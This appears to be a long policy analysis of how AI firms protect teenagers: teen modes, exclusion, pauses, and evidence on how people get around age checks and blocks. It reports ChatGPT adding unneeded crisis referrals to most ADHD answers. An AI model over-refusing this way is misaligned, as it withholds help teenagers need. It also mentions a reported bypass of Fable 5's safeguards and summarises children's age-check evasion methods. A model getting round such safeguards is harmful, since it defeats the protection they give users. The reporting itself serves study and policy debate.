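For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. The model improved on every test of detecting danger that no single message reveals, but OpenAI doesn't report separate results for teenagers.

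Common Sense Media found other problems in long chats. One tester told ChatGPT they had gone three days without sleep and were hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked it to forget this. ChatGPT removed the details from its memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult. In another chat, about psychosis, ChatGPT displayed a pop-up for choosing between two responses. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it displayed one requesting an App Store rating. These pop-ups should be easier to fix than the model's behaviour, because OpenAI controls when they appear.

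### Gemini, Meta AI and adult-only services

ChatGPT's terms exclude children under 13, while Google offers them a separate version of Gemini. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists both that version and Gemini with teen protections as "High" risk, one level below "Unacceptable". Parents can turn off the Gemini chatbot but not the AI answers in Google Search, which Common Sense Media (2026) found repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis. A restricted chatbot protects a child less if the same company puts AI answers at the top of every search.

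Meta relied more on turning functions off. Ortutay (2025) reported in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* that Meta planned to let parents block some or all AI characters and see what subjects their children discussed with them. Meta also planned to hold AI chats with teenagers to the standard of the PG-13 film rating, which warns parents of material unsuitable for younger children. Parents would not be able to turn off the general assistant, which Meta wanted to keep available for information and education.

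Josh Golin, who runs the campaign group Fairplay, said such announcements were meant to reassure parents and prevent laws Meta didn't want. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered the company to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those for AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Common Sense Media rates Meta AI "Unacceptable".

Anthropic, by contrast, requires users of Claude to be adults. This is an exclusion, but it stops only minors who obey the rule or whom the company detects. Minors who get in anyway have no teen version, and their parents receive no alerts. Even so, Common Sense Media rates Claude's risk as "Moderate", lower than that of Gemini with teen protections. The ratings come from separate assessments, so small differences mean little. But a chatbot that is cautious with everyone could be safer for a 15-year-old than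 one that depends on an unreliable teen mode.

### Over-blocking

A teen mode can also withhold help teenagers need. A teenager who is bleeding heavily or thinking of coming out to their parents may ask a chatbot because they are too embarrassed to ask anyone else.

In a 2026 test, Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT's advice on puberty, friendships, family conflict and coming out to be generally suitable for the user's age. Parents can turn off the Health feature, which connects ChatGPT to medical data, but their child can still ask general health questions.

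ChatGPT was overcautious about ADHD. The clinicians thought none of the 30 prompts on the subject called for a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's answers included one. A teenager who sees such advice after every question about concentration may ignore it when it matters. A chatbot that added a hotline to every answer would score 100% on crisis prompts, so a high score is informative only alongside the rate of unnecessary referrals.

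Role play is more debatable. When a shooting broke out in a scene about a father and daughter at a carnival, ChatGPT had the father take her hand and look for cover. That broke OpenAI's rule against violent role play, so Common Sense Media counted it as a failure. But many novels for teenagers contain worse, and a 17-year-old who writes fiction could reasonably object to the rule. OpenAI's alerts about violence, however, are meant to exclude fiction and gaming, according to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, the company's Swedish page on parental controls.

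OpenAI's published scores for minors and Common Sense Media's test both omit the share of harmless questions that the teen version refuses. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, but does not say whether this holds under the teen rules. Without the teen refusal rate, outsiders could not tell whether a company had raised its safety scores by refusing more of teenagers' harmless questions.

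### False reassurance

Torney and Radesky warned at the launch that unreliable alerts could give parents "a false sense of safety". After the tests, Common Sense Media made the same criticism of the whole product. For example, OpenAI announced an eating-disorder alert on 18 August but did not switch it on until 10 September. In between, parents who had read the announcement could have relied on an alert that was not yet active.

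OpenAI's help pages are more careful than its announcements. They explain that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns, and that Study Hours only set how a chat starts. But a worried parent is more likely to have heard of the launch than to have read them.

False reassurance could in principle cancel the benefit of a teen mode. Let m be the share of harm that the mode prevents, and s the share of the remaining harm that parents prevent by paying attention. The harm left over is then

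(1 − m)(1 − s).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that parents prevent 30% of the harm when there is no teen mode, leaving 70%. If a mode prevents 20% but parents relax and prevent only 10% of what remains, 72% of the harm is left (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), slightly more than before. The mode has to prevent at least 22% of the harm to make up for the lost attention. Parents might instead pay more attention after setting up the controls with their child. Exclusion also risks reducing parents' attention, since more Australian parents were unaware of their children's social media use after the ban.

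Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. OpenAI and other AI companies can't easily dismiss the group as hostile to the industry, because AI companies help fund its testing institute and OpenAI names it as a partner.

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues against exclusion and compares keeping teenagers from AI to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure shows how many of them could lose a useful tool if they were excluded, but it doesn't show that they avoid risky uses, since a teenager who asks about algebra may also ask about self-harm.

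### The missing comparison with exclusion

Choosing between a teen mode and exclusion would require following the same teenagers under both. Test accounts can't replace this because they record what ChatGPT writes but can't show whether teenagers lose sleep, grow attached to a chatbot or move to another app after losing access. So neither the 26% of crisis answers without a resource nor OpenAI's scores can be used as h_r, the average harm to a teenager in a restricted mode.

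A trial could recruit families willing to have their teenager use ChatGPT for Teens for three months and go without ChatGPT for another three, perhaps by setting Quiet Hours to cover the whole day. Researchers would record sleep, distress, schoolwork and the use of other chatbots in both periods. Half of the families would have to start with the months without ChatGPT, because a teenager who uses it first may carry a habit or an attachment into the second period. Teenagers in crisis would need a clinician throughout, but a trial that excluded them would miss the teenagers who could be helped or harmed most.

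## Where people go when a site checks ages or blocks them

The best measurements of displacement come from adult websites. Since 2023, 25 US states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are at least 18. In nearly all of them Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone, adults included. Its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used individual browsing records to trace what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites:

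- About 50 hours were already at sites that never restricted access.
- About 30 hours continued at the restricted sites, mostly through VPNs.
- About 10 hours moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones.
- About 10 hours disappeared from adult sites altogether.

Total time therefore fell by only about 10%. But the first 50 hours reveal nothing about how people respond to a block, because they never met one. For the 50 hours at sites that did restrict access, the shares are

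circumvention = 30/50 = 60%

displacement = 10/50 = 20%

ended = 10/50 = 20%.

Of the 40 hours that survived the block, 30 stayed with the original site, although free substitutes were a click away.

These are shares of time and can't simply replace the shares of people in the first section's formula. One heavy user who turns on a VPN can account for more time than dozens of occasional visitors who give up. About two-thirds of the devices in the study never visited an adult site. Among the rest, the heaviest third of users averaged 36.8 minutes a week and the lightest third 0.13 minutes.

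### How the researchers traced the hours

The records came from Comscore, a market research company that compensates people for installing software that logs the websites they visit. The panel covered about 555,000 computers and phones from 2022 to 2024. Comscore knows roughly where each panel member lives, so a Texan who uses a VPN still counts as a Texan. Most other traffic data would place that person wherever the VPN makes them appear to be.

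Brown and colleagues compared devices in each of 15 states with devices in states that had no block at the time, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after it. If weekly time on Pornhub fell by 0.8 minutes per device in one state and by 0.1 minutes in the states without a block, the estimated effect of the block would be a fall of 0.7 minutes. This method, *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the block. Their trends were close before the blocks.

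In the second month, time on Pornhub was 0.76 minutes a week lower per device than it would otherwise have been, a fall of 54%. The researchers attribute most of the remaining 46% to VPNs, which they could not observe directly. Some of it may come from people who opened Pornhub only to find a notice about the block, and in Louisiana, where Pornhub checks ages instead of blocking everyone, the method counts adults who passed the check as circumventing. Some of Comscore's regions also cross state borders. When the researchers kept only regions mostly within one state, the fall was about 60%, so devices assigned to the wrong state may account for a little of the apparent circumvention.

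The software also couldn't record private browsing. This could leave out a lot of visits, since about half of the online pornography viewers in a British survey for Ofcom said they always use private mode. Private browsing doesn't get anyone past a block, so it shouldn't create a false effect, but people who use it may respond differently from those who don't.

The results are hard to apply to minors, mainly because the panel contained none. The sites blocked everyone, so the data cover adults who lost access to something they could legally watch. Adults can pay for a VPN and don't have to hide it from a parent. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence about teenagers and found conflicting clues. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But viewing fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without,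 perhaps because some of the viewers had been children. Total viewing time fell by 15% or less in every group studied.

### What Google searches add

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google searches to study the same laws. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub had fallen by 51%, while searches for XVideos had risen by 48.1% and for VPNs by 23.6%.

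These percentages compare each state with an estimate of what would have happened there without the law. No single state is a good enough match for Louisiana, which acted first, so the researchers use a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of states without such a law. They choose the weights so that the mixture's past searches follow Louisiana's as closely as possible, then see how far the two diverge once the law begins. Suppose that 60% of state A and 40% of state B make the best match. If searches afterwards stand at 70 in A, 80 in B and 36 in Louisiana, then

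expected level = 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 74

effect = 36 − 74 = −38, or about −51%.

For the main results across many states, the researchers used a more general version that estimates nationwide patterns and how strongly each state follows them. They registered the design in advance, which limits the temptation to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the results held across 3,200 estimates using other reasonable choices.

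Google measures each search term against its own peak, so a 51% fall in a popular term can represent far more searches than a 48% rise in a less popular one. The 51% fall for Pornhub and 48% rise for XVideos therefore don't show that nearly everyone moved from one to the other. The browsing records can be compared directly because they measure both sites in minutes. Time on XVideos rose by 0.32 minutes a week and time on XNXX by 0.16, together less than two-thirds of the 0.76 minutes that Pornhub lost.

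Searches also don't measure visits directly, because regular visitors may use a bookmark and people who search for Pornhub may only want news about the block. Someone who searches for a VPN may not install one, and someone who does may then appear in another state's search data. Searches for "porn" rose by 4.3% even though Brown and colleagues found that viewing fell, possibly because people whose usual site had closed were looking for another.

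Even so, searches are a good guide to when interest rises and falls. Lang and colleagues found that searches closely tracked estimated visits to both sites (correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos). The browsing records show a similar fall for Pornhub (54%) but a smaller rise for XVideos (about 33%). Neither source can separate minors from adults.

### Britain, where the biggest sites comply

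The UK has required pornography services to use highly effective age checks since July 2025. The ten most popular services now have them, and adults who pass can still enter. XVideos, one of the main sites Americans turn to when another site checks ages or blocks them, checks ages in the UK.

Ofcom estimates that daily visits to about 21,000 adult services fell by roughly a third after the checks began. This is much larger than the 10% American fall, as one would expect when the best-known alternatives also have checks, but the two figures measure different things. Ofcom counts visitors rather than time, and counts a person twice if they visit two sites in a day. It also misses people whose VPN was already on when they opened the site. Daily users of VPN apps in the UK have risen from 1.2 million to 2.2 million, so some of the people missing from Ofcom's count are probably still using these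 sites through a VPN.

Smaller sites are much less likely to have age checks. Among the 200 or so most popular services, about 90% of those with the most traffic had introduced them, compared with a quarter or fewer of those with the least. Ofcom also examined 17 services that had never checked ages. Their traffic as a group was broadly stable, but ten of them grew, including one that went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. Since January 2026, the number of top-100 services with checks has fallen because services without them have entered the list. Displacement may therefore continue long after the eight weeks Brown and colleagues could observe.

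Competition discourages small sites from complying. The services that gave Ofcom figures typically paid about six pence per check, which most can afford. They lose more in advertising revenue when visitors refuse the check and leave, some of them for a rival that doesn't check ages. Ofcom tries to remove the rivals' advantage by pursuing them, and has opened 23 investigations covering 88 services. Of those services, 73% have since added checks or blocked British users.

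Researchers at Georgia Tech judged compliance with age-check requirements in Georgia and Texas to be low, although they detected age-check software on more than 1,500 websites there. Their automated search could have missed some checks, such as those that appear only after a user logs in.

### Tracking children's devices

Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) tracked how 701 UK children aged 8 to 14 used their devices. With their families' consent, researchers installed tracking software on the devices and recorded 28 days of use for each child between October 2025 and March 2026.

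In that time, 54 of the children (8%) opened a pornography service. Some may have done so by accident, since the study counted any service open for at least a second, but about five in eight of them arrived from a search engine at least once. Half of the 54 reached only services with age checks. Since 65% of the visits lasted under 10 seconds and 87% under 30 seconds, many children seem to have met a check and left.

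The children visited 257 different services, of which 46% had age checks, 7% blocked British users and 47% did neither. The services that did neither received 28% of the visits. Seven children opened 28 or more services in a month, and their quick visits to one after another suggest that some of them were looking for a service without a check.

Only five children who visited pornography services took part in both this study and an earlier one, done before Pornhub had checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more services than before. One 14-year-old boy had used only Pornhub in the first study, for 26 minutes. In the second, he spent an hour across 25 services, including 25 minutes on one that had no check. Five children are too few for an estimate, and they were older the second time, but the boy's record shows how a check can keep a child off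 one site while the child's total viewing rises.

Ofcom left one child out of most of its averages because that child accounted for more than half of all the time spent on pornography services. None of the services this child used had an age check. Leaving out such an extreme case makes sense when describing a typical child, but not when judging a measure meant to prevent harm. Including this child raises the average time among children who visited pornography services from 26 to 68 minutes a month.

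The study is better at detecting displacement than circumvention. Turning on a personal VPN on an iPhone switched off the tracker, so a child's activity could go unrecorded while the VPN was on. The software also couldn't track games consoles or some cheap tablets and laptops. Children knew about the tracking, and some may have behaved differently because of it. The study leaves out 15- to 17-year-olds, who are likely to be more interested in adult sites and better able to get around a check.

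Other Ofcom data suggest that a badly implemented check may barely affect these older teenagers. In both May and December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three biggest dating apps, although the apps had age checks by December. Some dating services were using face scans without a safety margin or liveness detection. The samples were small (193 and 118 teenagers), but they show no sign that the checks drove teenagers elsewhere, perhaps because few had to leave.

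### What children report about getting around checks

Surveys can cover older teenagers, as well as methods that a tracker misses. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), commissioned by the UK government, surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. Of these, 39% said they had got around an age check at least once and another 14% said they had tried and failed, so about three-quarters of those who tried had succeeded.

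Most of this evasion involved weak checks. Of all the children, 57% had been asked to tick a box and 56% to give their date of birth, but only 26% had been asked to scan their face and 17% to provide a government identity document. The most common way around a check was to pretend to be someone older, which 24% of all children had done, most often by giving a false date of birth. Another 10% had changed their apparent location. Far fewer had used a relative's identity details or altered their appearance.

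In a separate Ofcom survey, only 5% of children said they had got around a highly effective check in the previous 12 months. This is compatible with BMG Research's 39%, which covers any check at any time in the child's life. Both figures may be too low if children are unwilling to admit getting around checks. The 39% is a useful warning about services that rely on stated birthdays, but it doesn't measure how often children defeat a face scan or an identity check.

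The survey also found that 53% of children had chosen a website, app or game to avoid a check. Of all those surveyed, 37% had picked one with no check, 34% had picked one whose check was easy to pass, and some had done both. These choices should not all be counted as displacement. Among children who had chosen a service without a check, about half were looking for games and a third for online shops, while 21% wanted adult content. BMG Research accepts that some may have been thinking of services that had no reason to check ages. The question also didn't cover whether another service had turned the child away first.

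Some children get around restrictions for harmless reasons. Of the children who had changed their apparent location, 35% most recently did so to find adult content and 23% to find educational or other information. When a check covers a whole service, children who want only its harmless parts also have a reason to get around it.

Children who had got around checks said better checks would be the most effective deterrent (44%), followed by the threat of a permanent ban (40%) and a message to their parents (39%). They were predicting their own behaviour, and a ban from one service is a weak threat when they can easily find another service.

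### What makes people move

The share of services that comply sets the first limit on what a block can achieve. Suppose that all the American sites had restricted access and that 60% of the hours had again continued through VPNs. Of every 100 hours, another 20 would have ended as before, and the 20 that would otherwise have moved to another site could not have done so. Total viewing would have fallen by 40% if people had spent those last 20 hours on something else, or by 20% if they had used VPNs instead. Both figures are well above the 10% fall that Brown and colleagues measured. The estimate assumes that VPN use would otherwise stay the same, but more people might learn to use one if every familiar site closed.

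Where people go also depends on which well-known services comply. In the United States, almost all the displaced time went to XVideos and XNXX, and Brown and colleagues found no meaningful move to smaller sites, although their records covered more than 200,000 of them. In Britain, where the famous sites have checks, children visited 121 services that had no protection. Blocking one large service may therefore send people to its large competitors, while blocking all of them sends the most determined to obscure ones. If the obscure services are worse, blocking the last well-known alternative means that fewer people move, but those who do are harmed more on average.

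Where people go also depends on how easily they can find an alternative. Ofcom tested general searches for pornography in May 2026 and found that a third of the results on Google's first page led to services without protections. In a similar test of Bing the following month, the share was 54%. The tests imitated users who had not logged in, and both companies apply stricter settings when they infer that a user is a child. Both have agreed to look for ways to make unprotected services harder to find. That could affect thousands of small sites at once, whether or not they comply with the rules themselves.

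Whether people move to another site or get around the block also depends on how attached they are to a particular service and how much effort a workaround takes. Much of the time people spent on Pornhub stayed there, which suggests some loyalty to the site. But nearly half of American adults use VPNs, according to a survey that Lang and colleagues cite, so many people may have needed little or no effort to get past the block. An age check built into the phone could stop VPNs from getting around the block, because the phone would report the owner's age wherever the connection appeared to come from. Pornhub's owner favours this method, but Brown and colleagues note that it would not stop people from moving to sites that ignore the phone's report.

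### From adult sites to chatbots

A VPN helps only against a rule that depends on location. If an AI company excludes minors everywhere, pretending to be in another country doesn't help, and a teenager has to pass as an adult, move to another service or stop using chatbots. Users could therefore be less likely to get around restrictions on chatbots than on adult sites, and more likely to move to another service.

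The first section's formula shows why that matters. As a rough illustration, treat the American shares of time as shares of people, so that out of 100 people 60 stay, 20 move and 20 stop. If the original service causes a harm of 1 per person, exclusion reduces total harm when

60 + 20·h_d + 20·h_n < 100, or h_d + h_n < 2.

If people who stop suffer no harm (h_n = 0), exclusion helps unless the alternatives are at least twice as harmful as the original. Now suppose that half of the 60 who stayed can't get past the check and move instead. Thirty people stay, 50 move and 20 stop, and the condition becomes

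30 + 50·h_d + 20·h_n < 100.

With h_n still at zero, exclusion now fails once the alternatives are 1.4 times as harmful. A better check makes the result depend more on how harmful the alternatives are.

Users of AI companions have many alternatives. Child Mags' *How do teens really use AI companions?* refers to hundreds of companion apps. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that after Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors, teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for alternatives, and smaller developers tried to attract them. This is the most direct evidence that a ban on minors created a market for competitors. It also suggests that teenagers may not have to search for a new app, because developers may approach them first.

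The Bureau's description of one small platform gives reason to worry about h_d. Users can upload photos, about a third of which are tagged "intimate". The platform's moderation tool had flagged one conversation, out of thousands, as possible child sexual abuse material, though the Bureau could not verify this. An expert told the Bureau that such platforms were "slipping through the cracks" of British online safety law, much as small pornography sites often lack checks. One platform can't represent the whole market, and it is unclear how many of its users came from Character.AI or were minors.

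Attachment to a character may slow users' moves to other services, but it could also make them search harder for a replacement. Sherwood News reports that Character.AI gave some of its heaviest young users several more weeks of hour-long chats to reduce the disruption. Anyone measuring the ban's effect during those weeks would have missed these users leaving later, though they were the most likely to look for something similar. Some users might eventually run an open-weight model at home, where no company can check their age.

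A restricted mode probably causes less displacement than a block, because it removes only part of what people came for. Almost everyone who visits a pornography site wants what the block removes, while a student who uses ChatGPT for algebra loses little in the teen version. But a teenager could keep using ChatGPT for homework and go to another app for romantic role play, and OpenAI's count of active teenagers would not reveal the move. Ofcom's tracking software records apps as well as websites, so the next phase of its study, planned for later in 2026, could help show how common this is.

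## Temporary pauses

A pause has the same effect as exclusion until it ends. Pauses differ in what triggers them, who loses access, what those people can still use, what must happen before access returns, and who decides that it has happened. Meta's suspension of its AI characters for teenagers is the main case of a company pausing a feature to protect a vulnerable group. Governments forced two other pauses, which affected people of all ages. The best measurements of what users do during a pause come from one of these, and a detailed account of how access returned comes from the other.

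| | Meta's AI characters, 2026 | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planned redesign, after reports of sexual chats | Privacy concerns | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| Who lost access | Known and suspected teenagers worldwide | Everyone in Italy | Everyone worldwide |
| What stayed available | Meta's general assistant | Rival chatbots and coding tools | Anthropic's other models |
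| Condition for return | A new version is "ready" | Changes listed by the regulator | Never fully disclosed |
| Who decided | Meta | Data protection authority | US Commerce Department |
| Length | No end date | About four weeks | 19 days |

### Meta's AI characters

Meta's characters are chatbots with different personalities, which users create with the company's tools. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) cites a Reuters report on an internal Meta policy that allowed "sensual" conversations with underage users. Meta called the policy's wording an error and said it would retrain the characters to avoid subjects such as suicide with teenagers. In October 2025 it also promised parental controls.

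On 23 January 2026, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. The parental controls were not yet available. A spokesperson quoted in Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters* said Meta was developing new characters for adults and teenagers and didn't want to build the controls twice. The pause applied to anyone who had given a teen birthday and to people who said they were adults but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers, based on its age prediction. Other adults could still use the characters.

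*Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that the new characters would have parental controls and stick to topics such as education, sport and hobbies. But Mosseri and Wang had listed the same topic limit in October as a protection already in force, so the parental controls are the only clear improvement Meta described. In the announcement, Meta did not identify any fault the new version must correct or any test it must pass.

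It is unclear whether teenagers have regained access to the characters, or whether Meta has tested the new version. The company gave no timeline in January, and its later announcements concerned the assistant. In July it promised to alert parents if a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In October it added supervision to the Meta AI app, so parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026).

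### When a pause becomes an exclusion

"Ready" describes a product's progress, not its safety. Meta could meet that condition by releasing almost anything, or leave it unmet for years without breaking its promise.

A stronger exit condition would specify the fault, the test, the pass mark, who runs the test and a date for reporting the result. For example, Meta could ask outside testers to hold several hundred long conversations with the new characters from teen accounts, and readmit teenagers only if the share of sexual or otherwise dangerous replies fell below a published limit. If the characters still failed after six months, Meta would announce that they were closed to minors, so that teenagers would know not to wait for them.

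Without a date, outsiders can only guess whether a company is still working on a fix. Suppose that a share a of pauses will never end, and that each of the others has a chance q of ending in any month. If a pause is still in force after t months, the probability that it is permanent is

a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − q)^t).

With the invented values a = 0.2 and q = 0.1, this probability rises from 20% at the start to 42% after ten months and 67% after twenty. A published deadline would give an earlier warning, because a missed deadline is stronger evidence of trouble than another month without news.

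A precise condition also has a drawback, because a company may repair only what the test measures. This concern also applies to the pause Anthropic had to impose in June 2026.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners working on computer defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

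Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order was about foreigners, but the pause also affected Americans and people who used Fable 5 for work unrelated to security. A service that couldn't tell teenagers from adults would face the same choice if it had to pause a feature for teenagers.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. The report described a way around the model's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the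 Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined the case.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Before the full return, Anthropic added a new safeguard and made commitments to the US government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at a Commerce Department testing centre tested both the old and new safeguards. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick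 wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

It is still hard to say which of these ended the pause. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances were decisive. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the new safeguard resists others. Fable 5 also came back slightly more restricted, since Anthropic accepts that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

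Democrats in Congress criticized how the government reached its decision. At a House hearing in July, Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler said the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Export licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but a letter telling one company that it needs a licence does not require their approval. Kessler said his department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone.

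The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had previously held that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

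A private letter is fast. If Fable 5 really had given attackers a new capability, three months of public consultation would have been too slow. But the department could have acted at once and still published its reasons and exit condition soon afterwards, leaving out the details of the technique.

### What Italian developers did without ChatGPT

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. At the start of April it blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. It then listed changes OpenAI had to make by the end of the month, such as letting people object to the use of their data for training. ChatGPT returned in late April. The authority gave OpenAI until the end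 of September to introduce a full age-verification system, so the pause ended before OpenAI had made all the required changes.

Economists used the sudden block to study what people lose when a chatbot becomes unavailable. They compared Italian developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with developers in nearby countries.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 developers and report that output fell by around 50% in the first two working days, then recovered. The 50% figure measures only the chance that a developer released a finished version of a program, and it covers only developers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of this group made a release on an average day, so the fall was about 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of output did not change significantly.

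A later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced this one. It examined more than 36,000 developers over the four working days before the block and the four after. It found no significant change in overall output, but developers closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks. The chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days after the block, perhaps because ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing them down.

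Four days may be too short to detect the harm from a four-week block. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Productivity, measured by new projects and changes to code, fell by 6.4%, and developers' use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4%. After ChatGPT returned, activities such as reviewing others' code and discussing problems rose by 9.6%.

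The two studies differ on beginners, who lost the most productivity in the longer one. The longer study is a better guide to a pause of several weeks, although both studies count actions on GitHub, which doesn't measure how much the work was worth.

The 6.4% is also an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT and those who got around the block. If only 30% really lost access and the others carried on as before, the loss for each person affected would be

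6.4% / 0.30 ≈ 21%.

Many Italians looked for a way around the block. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that the index of Google searches about VPNs, which runs from 0 to 100, was 52.2 points higher on the first working day than it would otherwise have been. The effect faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points over the week. Some people also turned to Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number using its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9.4%, while use of its ordinary entry points hardly changed.

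The economists think the searches declined because people had found a way to reach ChatGPT again. People may also have given up or switched to another chatbot, since Claude and Google's Bard were still available. Neither searches nor Tor connections show how many people reached ChatGPT.

The search figures are a poor guide to Meta's pause, because the pause applies worldwide and users can't get around it with a VPN. The productivity losses are an even weaker guide, because developers used ChatGPT for work, while a teenager may talk to a character for company.

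### Time for a fix, and its price

The main argument for a pause is that it keeps people away from a known fault while engineers repair it. Without a pause, a company has to leave the fault in place or rush out a patch. A pause can also be narrow, as when Meta still let teenagers ask its assistant for help with homework.

Compliance with the pause is easier to check than a restricted mode, which can take thousands of prompts to test. Anyone can register an account with a teen birthday and see whether the characters are available. But this check covers only teenagers who give their real age. It doesn't show how many teenagers who give a false age Meta's age prediction detects, or whether the new version will be safer.

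One objection to pauses is that suddenly losing a chatbot can hurt people who are attached to it. Do and colleagues found more expressions of distress after companies changed or ended access to AI companions. Character.AI gave minors 27 days' notice and a shrinking time limit, while Meta said only that access would end "in the coming weeks". A pause can also keep an attached user waiting for something that won't come back. Meta is replacing its characters, so a teenager who returns may find the one they knew gone. Giving a firm date and letting users save their conversations would help, but an emergency may leave no time for notice. It is unclear how many teenagers were attached to Meta's characters or how they coped.

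Others may simply move to another service and stay there. In the first section's example with harmful alternatives, total harm was 85 under exclusion and 56 under the restricted mode. Suppose a company pauses its product for 12 weeks and then brings it back in a restricted mode for the other 40 weeks of the year. If everyone behaves as they would have without the pause, average harm over the year is

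(12 × 85 + 40 × 56) / 52 ≈ 63.

Now suppose that the 30 people who went elsewhere never return. They continue to suffer a harm of 1.5 each, or 45 in total, and the other 70 average 0.56 each, or about 39. Harm after the relaunch is then 84, and the pause has achieved almost nothing more than permanent exclusion would have. With the milder alternatives, harm after the relaunch would be lower if those 30 stayed away (about 62) than if they came back (about 67).

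Critics can also suspect a company of timing a pause to suit a court case. Meta announced its pause in an update to an old blog post, days before a trial over New Mexico's claim that its platforms had exposed children to sexual exploitation (Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*). Its lawyers had tried to exclude testimony about its chatbots from the trial, according to a Wired report that Engadget cites. But Meta had also promised to start introducing parental controls early in 2026, so a pause in January fits both explanations.

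A pause protects teenagers while it lasts, even if the company adopted it for legal reasons. The motive matters more for how the pause ends, because a company that acted under pressure may restore the feature once the pressure has gone, whether or not it has fixed anything. That would be harder to justify if the company had to publish its conditions for ending the pause and an outsider had to check that they were met. Regulators and courts could require this in settlements. In August 2026, Meta and 51 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia reached an agreement on protecting teenagers (Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026)), but it is unclear whether the agreement sets any terms for the characters' return.

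## Adults in crisis or dependent on a chatbot

OpenAI revokes access for people who try to use ChatGPT to plan violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that people at risk of harming themselves keep their access, and that ChatGPT tries to calm the situation and guide them to help. For adults who depend on a chatbot, companies also mostly restrict what it does in a conversation instead of closing the account.

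### Why companies rarely shut these adults out

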